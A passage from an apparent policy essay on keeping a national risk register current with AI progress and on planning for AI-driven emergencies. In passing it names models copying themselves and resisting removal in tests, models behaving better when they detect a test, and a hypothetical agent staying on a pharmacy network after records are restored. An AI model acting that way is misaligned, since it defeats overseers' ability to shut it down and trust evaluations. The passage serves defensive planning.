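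The last two editions came out 18 months apart, which is slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every five months, it grows about twelvefold in that time.

Officials could tie some register updates to test results. For example, if the AI Security Institute saw a model copy itself to another machine and resist removal, the risk owner would have 30 days to reassess the scenario. AI companies already have policies that tie safeguards to test results, but no national register is known to use such a rule. The main advantage is that officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster before reassessing a risk. The main drawback is false alarms, because a model may do something in a test that it rarely does in ordinary use. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so a clean result shouldn't automatically lower the risk score.

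Incidents are a useful second trigger. Narayan told Parliament that in each of the summer's reported cases, an agent had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement after receiving its task. An assessor could check a scenario's assumptions about how quickly somebody would notice against these cases. Near-miss reports would also help, though companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures.

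### Planning for common consequences instead

All these changes are based on the assumption that it matters whether AI has its own entry. The main alternative is to focus less on the list and prepare for the harms that many emergencies share, as the UK government already does with its stockpiles and expert response teams.

Unlike every design in the table, this approach works for dangers that nobody has thought of. If a government could fund only one thing, this would probably be the best choice.

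It has two weaknesses for AI. The first is that officials work out how much capacity they need from the scenarios on the list. If no listed scenario knocks out payments, pharmacies and telephones together for ten days, the shared capacity may be too small for an event that does. The UK government now advises companies to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at once. It could apply the same test to its own plans without mentioning AI.

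The other weakness of shared plans is that they deal with the damage and mostly leave the cause to others. That works for a storm, which ends by itself. But in the invented scenario, a pharmacy could restore its records from a backup in the morning and lose them again by the afternoon because the agent was still on the network.

The extra planning needn't be large. Officials would need to settle who can order a shutdown and which engineers to call, and they would need a way to tell that the agent was gone and backups it couldn't reach. Most of this could go in a short annex to the existing plan for a digital failure, and a one-day exercise would show whether the people named in the annex knew what to do.
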